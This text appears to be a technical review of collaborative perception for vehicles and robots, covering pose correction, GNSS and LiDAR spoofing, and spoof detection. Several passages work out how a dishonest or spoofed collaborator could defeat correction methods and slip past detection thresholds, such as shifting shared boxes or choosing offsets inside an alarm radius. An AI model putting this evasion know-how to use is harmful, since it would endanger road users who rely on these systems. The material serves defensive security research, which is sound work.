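| System | No noise | 0.2 m, 0.2° | 0.4 m, 0.4° | 0.6 m, 0.6° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, with box uncertainties | 0.730 | 0.730 | 0.730 | 0.730 |
| Late fusion | 0.907 | 0.490 | 0.275 | 0.239 |
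| Late fusion with correction | 0.903 | 0.818 | 0.758 | 0.672 |
| Multi-scale fusion | 0.914 | 0.860 | 0.799 | 0.768 |
| Full CoAlign system | 0.912 | 0.900 | 0.889 | 0.868 |

Correction greatly improved late fusion, but at the highest noise level late fusion still scored below the single agent's 0.730. The full system lost only 0.044. Its fusion network already tolerated pose errors fairly well, and correction added 0.100 at the highest noise level. Most of that gain came from aligning the boxes. Using the boxes' estimated uncertainties added only 0.003 to the full system and 0.015 to late fusion.

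Correction slightly lowered AP when the poses were exact, from 0.914 to 0.912 for multi-scale fusion, probably because the graph replaces an exact pose with one calculated from imperfect boxes.

Lu and colleagues also compared CoAlign with other methods designed to handle pose errors. Each pair of scores gives AP at IoU 0.7, first without noise and then with noise of 0.6 m and 0.6°.

| Method | OPV2V | DAIR-V2X |
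|---|---|---|
| V2X-ViT | 0.856 → 0.823 | 0.531 → 0.522 |
| V2VNet with the modules by Vadivelu and colleagues | 0.854 → 0.826 | 0.486 → 0.475 |
| FPV-RCNN | 0.840 → 0.200 | 0.505 → 0.410 |
| CoAlign | 0.912 → 0.868 | 0.604 → 0.570 |

FPV-RCNN also tries to correct poses, by matching vehicle centres and poles, but its accuracy still fell sharply on OPV2V, so a correction step doesn't guarantee robustness. On DAIR-V2X, the real dataset, CoAlign scored barely higher under noise than DiscoNet, which scored 0.566 without correcting poses. Pose errors do less harm on that dataset, so correcting them helps less.

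### When matching goes wrong

CoAlign depends on grouping boxes that belong to the same object. Suppose five identical cars are parked in a row, 6 m apart. The ego vehicle detects them 12, 18, 24, 30 and 36 m ahead. A false pose moves the collaborator's data 3.5 m forward, so its boxes appear at 15.5, 21.5, 27.5, 33.5 and 39.5 m.

Each of the first four boxes is now 3.5 m from its own car but only 2.5 m from the next one. If the software matches each box to the nearest car, it moves the collaborator's data another 2.5 m forward. The four pairs then line up perfectly, and the total error grows from 3.5 m to 6 m. The fifth box, now at 42 m, looks like a car that only the collaborator can see.

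The wrong match fits the four pairs as well as the right one, so the mistake cannot be detected from the objective E. Any error between 3 and 9 m would give the same 6 m result. An unevenly spaced car or a distinctive object elsewhere could resolve the ambiguity, but only if the matching uses the whole pattern and not just the nearest box.

A single wrong match can also spoil an otherwise good correction, because CoAlign squares the disagreements. If three cars correctly show an offset of 1.0 m and a false match shows −2.0 m, equal weighting gives a correction of 0.25 m and leaves three-quarters of the error. Vadivelu and colleagues use a Student's t-distribution to reduce the influence of such outliers. RoCo, as described in the CoAnchor study by Li and colleagues, alternates between matching objects and adjusting poses, so an early improvement in the poses can lead to better matches.

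Delay also makes moving objects unreliable landmarks. If most of the shared objects are cars moving in the same direction, the graph may treat their motion as a pose error and shift parked cars and walls too. Li and colleagues note that correcting the pose alone cannot make up for old data.

When the agents detect no objects in common, the ego vehicle has nothing to compare, and the false pose remains. This is most likely when their views barely overlap, which is also when the collaborator has the most new information to offer.

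A gradual attack might be easier to correct than a sudden one. While the drift is still below 3 m, the parked cars match correctly, and the system could use each frame's correction as the starting point for the next. But CoAlign aligns detections from one moment at a time, and Vadivelu and colleagues left the use of earlier frames to future work.

### Newer methods

In *HyDRA*, agents with compatible networks share feature maps, and the others share finished detection boxes. The system first fuses the feature maps and treats the resulting detections as fixed landmarks. It then adjusts only the poses of the agents that shared boxes. If no other agent is compatible, the ego vehicle's own detections serve as the landmarks.

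*HyDRA* weights each match by the agent's confidence squared, multiplied by the landmark's confidence to the power of 1.5. For the same landmark, a detection with a confidence of 0.5 gets 31% as much weight as one with a confidence of 0.9.

The researchers tested this on V2X-Real with noise of 0.4 m and 0.4°. AP at IoU 0.7, combined across vehicles, pedestrians and trucks, was 0.216. The same system scored 0.134 with CoAlign's correction and 0.157 with no pose correction, so CoAlign's correction made detection worse in this test. *HyDRA* attributes the weakness to adjusting all agents and objects together, which can spread one agent's error to the others.

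Even with the better correction, AP was about a third lower than the 0.335 the system scored without noise. MPDA, which has no explicit pose correction, scored higher under the same noise, with an AP of 0.251.

*HyDRA* matches a detection to a landmark only if they are less than 3 m apart and their headings differ by less than 20°. In the row of parked cars, this rule would make the failure more certain. A 3.5 m error puts the correct car outside the distance limit and the neighbouring car inside it, and the heading limit usually wouldn't rule out the neighbouring car because parked cars tend to have similar headings.

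The fixed landmarks also create a risk if the spoofed agent is compatible. *HyDRA* does not correct compatible agents' poses, so the spoofed agent's misplaced data could shift the landmarks, and the system would then adjust honest agents' poses to fit them. Its compatibility check would not catch this, since adding pose noise changed the average score by at most 0.0002. The method also assumes that agents are cooperative.

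*RSSA* makes the network more tolerant of pose errors instead of correcting the pose. Each agent reports how uncertain its pose is. The module adds the two agents' position variances to get the variance of their relative position. It then takes the reported relative pose and eight samples from the range that the uncertainties imply. It moves the collaborator's feature map to each of these nine poses and averages the results, giving more weight to the more probable poses. This spreads the features over the area where they might belong.

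With CoBEVT on V2XSet, this sampling step raised AP at IoU 0.7 from 0.705 to 0.737 at a noise level of 0.4 m and 0.4°. The whole *RSSA* module added 14.6 ms of processing per frame. Combining the module with CoAlign's correction worked better than using either one alone at every noise level tested.

As the earlier filter example showed, a spoofed vehicle can report a false position with a small uncertainty. If both agents report a standard deviation of 0.2 m on each axis, their relative position has a standard deviation of 0.28 m on each axis. If spoofing shifts the reported relative position by 1 m, the true position is about 3.5 standard deviations away, so the samples would almost never come close to it.

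*RSSA* tested stated uncertainties from half to one and a half times the correct value and found only a slight loss in performance. Larger overstatements also had little effect. With a true noise level of 0.4 m and 0.4°, AP was 0.739 when the stated uncertainty was 1.0 m and 1.0°, and 0.733 when it was 4.0 m and 4.0°. This suggests that the network depends only weakly on the stated uncertainty and gets most of its tolerance from training on noisy poses. With a bias of 0.6 m and 0.6° added to the random noise, AP was still 0.708. The tests did not include a large false offset with a very small stated uncertainty, which is the case most relevant to spoofing.

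Some methods combine correction and tolerance. *CoRA* (2025) compares the agents' detection outputs and multiplies each part of the collaborator's output by a learned matching score. This could reduce the influence of misplaced boxes. But the score depends on agreement with the ego vehicle's output, so it might also suppress an object that only the collaborator can see.

### What changes under attack

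A spoofed collaborator is the most favourable case for correction because its boxes still show where objects are relative to its own sensors, even though its GNSS position is false. CoAlign can therefore recover the relative pose if the agents share enough objects and the software matches them correctly. The attacker's timing matters more than the choice of direction, which has no effect in itself. The attack would have a better chance on an empty road, where there are few objects to match, or near a row of parked cars, where the software could match the wrong ones.

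The same correction works against a dishonest collaborator that changes only its pose. If the collaborator can also change its boxes, it can defeat CoAlign in at least two ways. One is to report a false pose and move its boxes to match the ego vehicle's detections. The graph then contains no mismatch to correct, and the ego vehicle uses the false pose to place the feature map.

The collaborator could also report its true pose but shift all its boxes 1 m to the ego vehicle's left. CoAlign would then move the collaborator 1 m to the right to make the boxes line up, so the collaborator's genuine feature map would also end up 1 m out of place. Without the correction step, the false boxes would not affect feature fusion.

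The attacker also controls the stated variances, and very small ones would give false boxes great weight in the sum. If no single shift fit those boxes, they could distort the estimated object positions and the estimated poses of honest collaborators. Lu and colleagues did not design CoAlign for this situation or test it with false boxes.

Pose correction also fails against PosePert, the attack in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*. The attack alters one car in the feature map, and moving the whole map to fix that car would misplace everything else.

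If an attacker spoofs the ego vehicle, correction can fix the relative poses but not the map positions. Suppose the ego vehicle's reported position is 3 m too far east. Because CoAlign keeps this false pose fixed, it shifts every collaborator's pose 3 m east. The shared data then line up with the ego vehicle's own sensor data, and the hidden car appears at the correct distance and direction. But all the agents' map positions are now 3 m off, enough to put them in the wrong lanes.

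If the graph instead held a surveyed roadside unit's pose fixed, it could also correct the ego vehicle's map position, as long as the vehicle and the roadside unit detect some of the same objects. Without such a reference, the graph cannot detect a shift common to all the agents.

### Tests on optimised pose errors

In their AdvGPS paper, Li and colleagues test only one method designed to handle pose errors, V2X-ViT. They mention pose regression as an existing approach but do not test it.

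| Method | Corrects the pose | Types of error in its own tests | Tested on optimised pose errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2X-ViT | No | Random | Yes, in AdvGPS |
| Vadivelu and colleagues | Yes | Random, biased | No |
| CoAlign | Yes | Random | No |
| *HyDRA* | For some agents | Random | No |
| *RSSA* | No | Random, biased | No |

AdvGPS pushed V2X-ViT's score below that of a single vehicle, despite V2X-ViT's tolerance for pose errors. The closest test of CoAlign is the same-position attack by Ni and colleagues, which is cruder than AdvGPS.

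CoAlign might do well against the horizontal part of AdvGPS. The largest horizontal error is 1.58 m, which is small enough for CoAlign to match most cars correctly, and its graph can correct each collaborator's pose separately. AdvGPS can also change height by up to 1.395 m. CoAlign, HyDRA and the method by Vadivelu and colleagues correct only x, y and heading, so errors in height, roll and pitch would remain.

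Poses from the existing AdvGPS attack would also be too easy a test, because the attack did not account for correction. An attacker who knew about the correction step would look for errors that cause wrong matches. Gradients handle the abrupt changes in clustering poorly, so a direct search over x, y and heading might work better.

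## Can agents align their data without satellite positions?

Agents can often align their data without satellite positions. One option is to match the objects that two agents both detect. *Robust Collaborative Perception without External Localization and Clock Devices* (Lei, Ni and colleagues, 2024) reports an average position error of about 0.3 m with this method, but it needs several shared objects in a distinctive layout. An agent can also compute its position from its own LiDAR if earlier drives have recorded the area. False satellite signals do not directly affect either method, but false laser pulses can disrupt LiDAR. In outdoor tests, they shifted LiDAR-based positions by 2.8 to 8.4 m.

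### Matching objects by the distances between them

CoAlign and similar methods start from a reported pose and adjust it. FreeAlign, by Lei and colleagues, ignores the reported pose and uses the distances between detected cars instead. If two agents detect the same group of cars, both can calculate the same set of distances, wherever the agents are and whichever way they face.

Each agent first runs its own detector. FreeAlign turns each agent's boxes into a graph, with a node for each object and an edge between every pair of objects. It then searches for the largest group of objects that appears in both graphs. The search starts from every possible pair of objects, one from each graph, and adds another pair only if the distances to the objects already matched are nearly the same in both graphs. FreeAlign then favours matches with many objects and small discrepancies.

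In practice, detected boxes are slightly misplaced, and unrelated pairs of cars can be the same distance apart by chance. FreeAlign therefore uses a neural network to describe each edge by its length and the layout of the objects around it. Training teaches the network to give similar descriptions to the same pair of objects seen by two agents, and different descriptions to other pairs.

In this example, both agents detect the same three cars, but neither has the other's position. Coordinates are in metres ahead of each agent and to its left. The ego vehicle detects A at (20, 3), B at (28, −3) and C at (44, 3). The collaborator detects P at (16, 1), Q at (32, 7) and R at (40, 1).

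| Ego vehicle's pair | Distance | Collaborator's pair | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10.0 m | R and Q | 10.0 m |
| B and C | 17.1 m | Q and P | 17.1 m |
| A and C | 24.0 m | R and P | 24.0 m |

Only the assignment A = R, B = Q and C = P fits all three distances. The line from A to C points straight ahead for the ego vehicle, and the same line, from R to P, points straight back for the collaborator, so the two agents face opposite directions.

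Turning R's coordinates by 180° gives (−40, −1). Car A is at (20, 3), so the collaborator must be at (20 + 40, 3 + 1), which is 60 m ahead and 4 m to the left. This is the correct relative position, and the ego vehicle can also use it to place the hidden car. With more than three objects, FreeAlign uses a robust fitting method that limits the influence of bad matches.

### Few shared objects and repeated layouts

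Two shared objects are not enough to align the data if the software has only their positions. Suppose the agents share only cars A and C. The correct match still places the collaborator 60 m ahead, but matching A with P and C with R fits the distance between the two cars equally well. The incorrect match places the collaborator 4 m ahead and 2 m to the left, facing the same way as the ego vehicle.

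FreeAlign discards a collaborator's message if it finds too few shared objects. Lei and colleagues assume that agents collaborate only when they are close enough for their fields of view to overlap. As with CoAlign, this need for overlap rules out some of the most useful cases for collaboration.

The row of five cars parked 6 m apart could mislead FreeAlign as well as CoAlign. If the ego vehicle detects the first four cars and the collaborator the last four, the correct match contains three shared cars. Shifting the collaborator's data by one parking space matches all four cars perfectly, so a search for the largest match would choose an alignment that is 6 m wrong.

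Ni and colleagues add more information to the match in CoBEVGlue. Their graph includes each object's length and width, the angles between objects and their relative headings. CoBEVGlue also tracks objects over time, so each match has to be consistent with the one in the previous frame. This would help with the two-car example, but a row of identical parked cars could still be ambiguous.

Eight numbers describe each object. At four bytes per number, 50 objects would take up about 1.6 kB, far less than the dense point clouds that other alignment methods need.

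A reported GNSS position could also rule out some wrong matches. Lei and colleagues suggest using it to narrow the search, and using FreeAlign to check whether the GNSS signal is reliable. But if the software trusted a false position, it could exclude the correct match.

### How well FreeAlign works

Lei and colleagues counted an alignment as an error if it was more than 3 m off, a distance at which even an otherwise perfect box would fail a lenient IoU threshold of 0.3. The error rate was 0.56% on OPV2V and 0.46% on DAIR-V2X. The average position errors were 0.27 m and 0.32 m, small enough for most cars to pass an IoU threshold of 0.5. They do not specify whether discarded messages count as errors.

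The search method contributed most to this accuracy. When FreeAlign used a single starting pair and raw distances, the error rate on DAIR-V2X was 31.39%. Checking new objects against several matched pairs reduced it to 1.38%, and adding learned edge descriptions reduced it to 0.46%.

The researchers also gave the fusion methods deliberately misleading poses. The table shows AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 under this attack, without and with FreeAlign. A single vehicle scored 0.78 on OPV2V and 0.66 on DAIR-V2X.

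| Fusion method | OPV2V | DAIR-V2X |
|---|---|---|
| V2VNet | 0.40 → 0.75 | 0.39 → 0.60 |
| DiscoNet | 0.47 → 0.79 | 0.54 → 0.70 |
| V2X-ViT | 0.59 → 0.89 | 0.52 → 0.65 |
| Where2comm | 0.30 → 0.71 | 0.44 → 0.67 |
| CoAlign | 0.30 → 0.94 | 0.61 → 0.73 |

FreeAlign helped in every case, although four of the ten scores remained below the single-vehicle result. Because FreeAlign doesn't use the reported poses, the size of the pose error should not affect its results. The test therefore measures how well object matching works on these datasets and does not cover an attacker who falsifies the boxes.

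FreeAlign can also correct a false clock. It compares the collaborator's graph with the ego vehicle's graphs from several recent moments and picks the best match. This works only if the scene is changing. It found the correct moment in 79% of cases on OPV2V and 66% on DAIR-V2X. The average timing errors were 23 and 46 ms, equivalent to 0.3 and 0.6 m of travel for a car at 50 km/h. In a test on OPV2V with a 400 ms delay and a 300 ms clock error, AP was 0.86 with FreeAlign and 0.57 with a delay-correction method that relied on the clock.

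### Locating each agent from its own LiDAR

If every agent can find its position on the same map, the agents don't need to see any of the same objects to align their data. *V2VLoc* (Lin, Xia and colleagues, 2026) replaces the stored 3D map with the weights of a neural network trained to recognise places from LiDAR scans.

For each LiDAR point, the network predicts where that point lies in the world. The software then finds the vehicle pose that best fits these predictions. The network also predicts its own error, ε, and converts it into a confidence:

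confidence = 1 / (1 + ε²)

A predicted error of 0.5 gives a confidence of 0.8, and an error of 2 gives 0.2. Each agent sends its pose, confidence and feature map to the ego vehicle, which uses the poses for a first alignment. A second network, PASTAT, uses the confidences to estimate the remaining shift in x, y and heading, then combines features from several frames.

Lin and colleagues tested the system in simulated towns with two to four vehicles per scene. PASTAT reached an AP of 0.712 at an IoU threshold of 0.5, compared with 0.630 for CoAlign and 0.373 for one vehicle alone. All the fusion methods used poses from the same LiDAR localiser, so the gap between PASTAT and CoAlign reflects how they handled those poses and doesn't show how LiDAR compares with GNSS.

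Lin and colleagues also tested the rival methods with exact poses and with random noise of 1 m and 1°. The table below compares those results with those for LiDAR-based poses.

| Fusion method | Exact poses | LiDAR-based poses | Exact poses plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoAlign | 0.654 | 0.630 | 0.525 |
| V2X-ViT | 0.691 | 0.627 | 0.566 |
| TraF-Align | 0.731 | 0.668 | 0.595 |
| Where2comm | 0.599 | 0.494 | 0.578 |
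| PASTAT | Not reported | 0.712 | Not reported |

LiDAR-based poses lowered CoAlign's AP by only 0.024, but they lowered Where2comm's by 0.105, more than the random noise did. Errors from LiDAR localisation depend on the surroundings and do not follow the normal distribution used in most noise tests. TraF-Align with exact poses scored slightly higher than PASTAT with LiDAR-based poses, so accurate GNSS can still be useful.

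The confidence value appears to be particularly useful. In tests that added one component at a time, it raised AP from 0.527 to 0.634. The network that estimates the remaining shift then raised AP to 0.667, and using several frames raised it to 0.712.

### What the alignment success rates mean

Lin and colleagues report an alignment success rate of 98.35% for LightLoc, an existing LiDAR localiser, and 60.26% for FreeAlign. They count an alignment as successful if its position error is below 3 m, but a sideways error less than a quarter as large can make a correct car detection fail at an IoU of 0.5. LightLoc therefore rarely erred by 3 m or more, but the success rate does not show how often its poses were accurate enough for fusion. The comparison gives no success rate for the localiser that supplied the poses in the detection tests.

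FreeAlign's failure rate of about 40% is far higher than the error rates below 1% in its original tests, which used the same 3 m limit. Lin and colleagues gave FreeAlign the true object boxes, so poor detection does not explain the difference. They argue that object matching becomes unstable when agents see few of the same objects, which suggests that FreeAlign's success depends heavily on the traffic scene.

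LiDAR localisation instead requires a network trained on earlier drives through the same area, and Lin and colleagues recorded 31 km of simulated roads for this purpose. The network could not locate a vehicle in a town missing from its training data, and roadworks or new buildings might reduce its accuracy.

This requirement also limited the test on real data. V2V4Real contains only one pass through each location, so the researchers could not train their localiser on it. Instead, they added random noise to the dataset's poses and calculated the confidence from that error, which a real vehicle would not know. PASTAT scored 0.615 and CoAlign 0.589, but this does not show that the complete system works on real roads.

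### How robot teams find each other

Robots in tunnels and buildings need ways to find their relative poses without satellite positions. In joint SLAM, each robot builds its own map. When two robots recognise the same place, the software computes a link between their paths. It uses many such links to join the maps.

*Resilient and Distributed Multi-Robot Visual SLAM* (Tian, Chang and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of the Kimera-Multi system with up to eight wheeled robots on the MIT campus. The robots exchange short summaries of their camera images. If two summaries are similar enough, one robot sends the other more detailed image features, from which the software computes a relative pose.

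Similar corridors and other repeated scenery can cause false links. On a mixed indoor and outdoor dataset covering 7.8 km, Kimera-Multi found about 1,250 links. Only 27% of them were within 10 cm and 10° of the truth, but 10 cm is a strict limit, so many of the others may have been only slightly less accurate.

The software therefore has to reject links that conflict with the rest. *Kimera-Multi* (2020), an earlier version, searched for the largest set of links that agreed with each other. The version that Tian and colleagues tested reduces the influence of conflicting links while it adjusts the robots' paths. A robot can join the shared map only if at least three links support its position.

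Rejecting links too strictly can cause misalignment when links are scarce. In one test in *Kimera-Multi* (2021), the software rejected the only link to one robot's path, which left that path misaligned with the others. Links that agree can also be wrong, because a dishonest robot could supply several false links that agree with each other.

Kimera-Multi's average path error on the mixed dataset was 7.7 m when the robots calculated the map together, and 5.8 m when a central computer did. The shared calculation took nearly three minutes on average. These errors are measured over whole paths, so two robots that have just recognised the same place may estimate their relative pose much more accurately. Even so, the system is better suited to mapping than to frame-by-frame fusion of moving objects.

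*Communication-Efficient Relative Pose Estimation with Vision Foundation Models for Ephemeral Collaborative Perception* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes CERPE, a system for estimating relative poses during short encounters without building a shared map. Robots exchange image summaries and send a full image only when their views seem to overlap. A pretrained vision network then estimates the relative pose from the two images. When the views stop overlapping, CERPE updates the last estimate using each robot's own movement, so errors build up until the views overlap again.

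CERPE produced a pose for every image pair, but in real driving its errors averaged 8.26 m in position and 3.6° in orientation, far too large for combining car detections. Much of the position error came from estimating distance, and it fell to 2.94 m when the researchers supplied the correct scale. For three small indoor robots, the errors were 0.54 m and 4.9°.

In the same study, NOPE, a method that matches objects between camera images, confused two similar black cars and placed the other vehicle in nearly the opposite direction. It produced a pose for only 45% of the real driving pairs. It produced none for the indoor pairs, because the rooms lacked the cars and pedestrians it needs.

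Robots can also measure their relative positions directly. Some radios time how long a signal takes to travel between two robots, which gives the distance but not the direction. Software can find the direction by using several antennas or combining measurements from different positions. A camera that sees the other robot gives its direction immediately, but fog or an obstacle can block the view.

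### External cameras that correct a robot's pose

Fixed cameras can locate a robot without using its own sensors. In *External Camera-based Mobile Robot Pose Estimation for Collaborative Perception*, Bultmann, Memmesheimer and Behnke (2023) mounted four cameras in a cluttered indoor area of about 240 m². A neural network found distinctive points on the robot's base in each image, and software calculated the robot's pose from these points and the cameras' previously measured positions.

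When at least two cameras saw the robot, the average position error was below 3 cm. With a single camera, the error was 14 cm, but it fell to about 4 cm after the software filtered out implausible changes and combined the result with the robot's measured movement. The robot's own LiDAR-based navigation was off by 19 cm on average.

The researchers then sent corrections to the robot whenever it stopped at a waypoint. Over a path of about 40 m, this reduced its root-mean-square position error from 17.5 to 5.5 cm. On a route of about 60 m, the robot completed all five runs with corrections but only one of five without them.

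The experiment covered ordinary localisation errors, not an attack. It also depended on cameras with known positions, and the robot could accept corrections only while stationary. Moving vehicles would need faster updates, but a surveyed roadside camera at a junction could provide a similar outside reference.

### False laser pulses instead of false satellite signals

LiDAR localisation can resist GNSS spoofing, but an attacker can shine a laser at the LiDAR sensor to add false points to a scan or hide real ones. The localisation software may then match the altered scan to the wrong position.

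*SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) tested this outdoors on a ground vehicle, using three common LiDAR localisation programs. The table gives the root-mean-square error in metres.

| Localisation program | Real points removed | False points added |
|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 8.4 | 4.8 |
| A-LOAM | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| hdl_localization | 4.2 | 2.8 |

All these errors are large enough to ruin the alignment of shared data. The total error may be even larger, because the researchers measured the distance to the nearest point on the normal path. A position that was wrong only along the path would have counted as nearly correct.

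The programs used LiDAR alone, without inertial sensors or GNSS. They were most vulnerable in open areas, because most of the useful features there could lie in one direction. Where buildings surrounded the vehicle, the unaltered part of the scan was usually enough to keep the position accurate.

Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) found in *D-SLAMSpoof* that this protection is limited. Their newer attack changes the false points over time, so errors accumulate even in places with many distinct features. In simulated attacks on recorded drives, it caused an error of at least 3 m in 87.2% of trials on average, compared with 22.8% for a fixed pattern of false points.

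Two of the three programs in this study combined LiDAR with inertial sensors, which the SLAMSpoof study had suggested as a possible defence. In real indoor trials, the newer attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against all three programs. The researchers processed each recording 100 times with different random settings, so this rate does not come from 100 separate physical attacks.

The D-SLAMSpoof study also proposes a defence called ISD-SLAM, which compares the speed and direction from LiDAR localisation with those from inertial sensors or wheel rotation. If they disagree too much, the vehicle stops using the LiDAR position and estimates its movement from the other sensors, then restarts LiDAR localisation when the attack ends.

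In simulation, the defence detected 97% of the spoofing errors, and 96% of its alarms were correct. It also prevented the sudden growth in position error. But the researchers had to choose its settings in advance, which they acknowledge is difficult for an unknown route. Its inertial estimate would drift during a long attack, and a slowly growing LiDAR error might not create a large enough difference to trigger an alarm.

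Some newer LiDAR units also make false reflections easier to reject by varying the timing of their pulses or giving them a recognisable signature. Nagata and colleagues expect D-SLAMSpoof to be less effective against these units.

LiDAR spoofing could be harder to correct than GNSS spoofing in collaborative perception. GNSS spoofing leaves the shared sensor data genuine, but false laser pulses can corrupt both an agent's estimated position and the objects it detects, because both often come from the same scan. Neither SLAMSpoof nor D-SLAMSpoof tested this effect on shared detection or attacked a learned localiser like the one in V2VLoc.

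A dishonest collaborator could mislead FreeAlign without a laser. As with CoAlign, it could shift all its boxes by the same amount but send its genuine feature map. The distances between the boxes would stay the same, so FreeAlign would find a perfect match and misplace the feature map.

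## Can comparing poses expose an attack?

Comparing poses can expose a false position if the ego vehicle has an independent measurement of the collaborator's position and the error is clearly larger than normal. Smaller errors can still do harm without raising an alarm. In the worked example below, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate accepts differences of up to about 1.55 m, but a sideways error of 0.67 m is enough to turn a correct detection into a miss. Other defences compare the content of the shared data. One detected more than 80% of attacks in simulation, but the published tests of these defences used falsified objects or features, not false poses.

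### Comparing a claimed pose with a measured one

The poses that two agents report give a claimed relative position. If the ego vehicle can see the collaborator, its LiDAR gives a measured one. The difference between the two is the residual, r. Both positions contain errors, so the software scales the residual by the error it should expect:

d² = r^T (S_claimed + S_measured)⁻¹ r

Each S is a covariance matrix, which describes how much the error varies on each axis and how errors on different axes vary together. The test is the chi-squared test from localisation filters, extended to more than one dimension. The matrices can be added only if the two errors are independent, so the measured position must not rely on the same GNSS data.

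Suppose the standard deviation on each axis is 0.5 m for the claimed relative position and 0.1 m for the LiDAR measurement. The residual then has a variance of 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26 m² on each axis. In two dimensions, 99% of residuals without an attack give a d² below 9.21, so the alarm radius is √(9.21 × 0.26), or about 1.55 m.

An offset of 1.118 m on one axis, the maximum in AdvGPS, gives a d² of 4.8 by itself and passes the test. Ordinary errors would add to this offset and push about 26% of frames over the test's threshold, compared with 1% without an attack. A single frame is therefore weak evidence of whether an attack is happening.

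A better LiDAR would barely reduce the radius, because most of the expected error comes from the claimed position. Even a perfect LiDAR measurement would only reduce the radius to 1.52 m. If more accurate positioning cut the error in the claimed position to 0.1 m per axis, the radius would fall to 0.43 m.

A 1% false-alarm rate is also high for a check that runs ten times a second, since each collaborator would trigger a false alarm every ten seconds on average. If errors were independent between frames, limiting false alarms to one an hour would require a radius of about 2.34 m.

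The result also depends on who supplies the expected error. A dishonest collaborator could report a standard deviation of 2 m, which would widen the radius to 6.1 m, so the ego vehicle would need to limit the uncertainty it accepts. A spoofed collaborator may instead report a small uncertainty, which makes the test stricter and the false position easier to catch.

### Choosing an independent measurement

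Radio ranging measures only distance, so it can miss a large sideways error. In the street scene, the collaborator is 60 m ahead of the ego vehicle and 4 m to the left, so the true distance is 60.13 m. If spoofing shifts its reported position 3 m west, the claimed distance becomes 60.41 m. The residual is only 0.28 m, although the false pose misplaces the hidden car by 3 m.

A camera would do better here because it measures direction, and the true direction is 3.8° to the left while the claimed one is 6.7°. But a camera estimates distance poorly, so it could miss an error along the line of sight, whereas LiDAR measures both direction and distance.

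Direction checks also depend on the ego vehicle's heading. At 60 m, a heading error of 0.5° moves the claimed position sideways by 0.52 m relative to the LiDAR measurement. This sideways error grows with distance, and the covariance matrix should include it.

The ego vehicle must also match each message to the visible car that sent it. LiDAR does not identify the sender, so a false position could pass the check if it coincides with another car. If a building or truck hides the collaborator, the ego vehicle cannot measure its position directly. It could still estimate the relative pose from objects both vehicles detect, as CoAlign's graph does, and compare that estimate with the reported pose.

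### Why averaging helps less than it seems to

If the errors in ten frames are independent, averaging the residuals divides their standard deviation by √10. The alarm radius then falls from 1.55 m to 0.49 m, which is small enough to detect an offset of 1.118 m reliably.

But GNSS errors usually persist from one frame to the next. The table shows the radius after averaging ten frames under three assumptions about the claimed position. The LiDAR errors are independent in every case.

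| Error in the claimed position over the ten frames | Alarm radius |
|---|---|
| Independent in each frame | 0.49 m |
| Half the variance stays constant, half is independent | 1.13 m |
| Stays constant | 1.52 m |

If half the variance stays constant, an offset of 1.118 m still falls just inside the limit. Software that assumed independent errors would set the radius at 0.49 m and raise many false alarms. A longer average would include more independent GNSS errors, but two cars approaching each other may share useful data for only a few seconds.

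### Which agent is wrong?

A residual between two agents shows that their poses conflict, but not which pose is false. Moving the collaborator's reported position 3 m west has the same effect on the residual as moving the ego vehicle's reported position 3 m east. LiDAR cannot distinguish the two cases because it measures only the relative position.

A third agent can help if all three can measure one another. The next table shows the size of each residual without ordinary errors, where B and C are collaborators.

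| False reported positions | Ego and B | Ego and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, 3 m west | 3 m | 0 m | 3 m |
| C, 3 m west | 0 m | 3 m | 3 m |
| Ego, 3 m east | 3 m | 3 m | 0 m |
| B and C, 3 m west | 3 m | 3 m | 0 m |

If only one position is false, the two residuals that involve that agent identify it. But the last two rows are identical, and their residuals point in the same directions. If spoofing shifts both collaborators by the same amount, a majority vote would wrongly identify the ego vehicle as the one with the false position.

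A surveyed roadside unit can resolve the ambiguity because its position doesn't depend on current satellite signals. If the ego vehicle's reported position agrees with its measured position relative to the unit, B and C are wrong. This works only if the survey is correct and no attacker controls the unit. A roadside unit that keeps updating its position from GNSS could be spoofed along with the vehicles.

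The ego vehicle can use the relative pose measured by LiDAR to align a collaborator's data without knowing which reported position is false. It does need to know when it has to choose a lane on a map, combine data from agents it cannot measure, or decide which agent to exclude.

### Receivers with known spacing

Before sharing its position, a vehicle can check it by comparing two GNSS receivers mounted a known distance apart. Tippenhauer and colleagues showed that a single spoofing transmitter makes both receivers compute the same position, so their measured spacing falls to about zero. Swaszek, Hartnett and colleagues studied this type of detector in *Analysis of a Simple, Multi-Receiver GPS Spoof Detector* (2013), and Kai Jansen and Christina Pöpper later set out to determine the spacing it needs in practice.

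The receivers must be far enough apart that normal errors rarely make their measured positions coincide. Ruhr University Bochum's *Navigation systems are easy prey for hackers* (2016) puts the minimum at 2–3 m, based on the pair's early rooftop tests. This spacing suits trucks and ships better than phones. A car might have room for 2 m, but not much more.

*Multi-receiver GPS spoofing detection* (2016) describes the first working version, which the researchers tested with genuine and spoofed signals. Nearby receivers share some errors, so subtracting one position from the other removes part of them. This makes the measured spacing more accurate than it would be with independent errors. By accounting for this correlation, the researchers could place the receivers significantly closer together than earlier work had suggested.

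Detecting an attack still leaves the vehicle without a reliable GNSS position. *Results on GNSS Spoofing Mitigation Using Multiple Receivers* (2022) addresses this by identifying individual false signals. It models the false pseudorange for satellite k at receiver i as

ρ_i^k = s^k + d_i + c t_i + noise

Here s^k is the distance that the false signal imitates, d_i is the distance from the attacker's antenna to receiver i, and c t_i is that receiver's clock error in metres (attacker timing errors, which are the same at both receivers, are omitted). Subtracting the pseudorange at receiver j removes s^k and leaves (d_i − d_j) + c(t_i − t_j). This difference is the same for every false satellite signal, so subtracting the difference for a second one leaves only noise.

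This "double difference" is usually not zero for genuine signals, because each satellite lies in a different direction. The software tests every combination and removes a pseudorange if it appears in at least three double differences that are consistent with zero. It can then compute a position from the remaining signals.

In simulator tests, the method worked when the receivers were at least 5 m apart. At 20 m, it correctly authenticated six of seven pseudoranges within 30 seconds. Using the phase of the radio wave allowed the receivers to be closer together but required more precise synchronisation. The researchers also tested the method outdoors against an attack that rebroadcast genuine signals.

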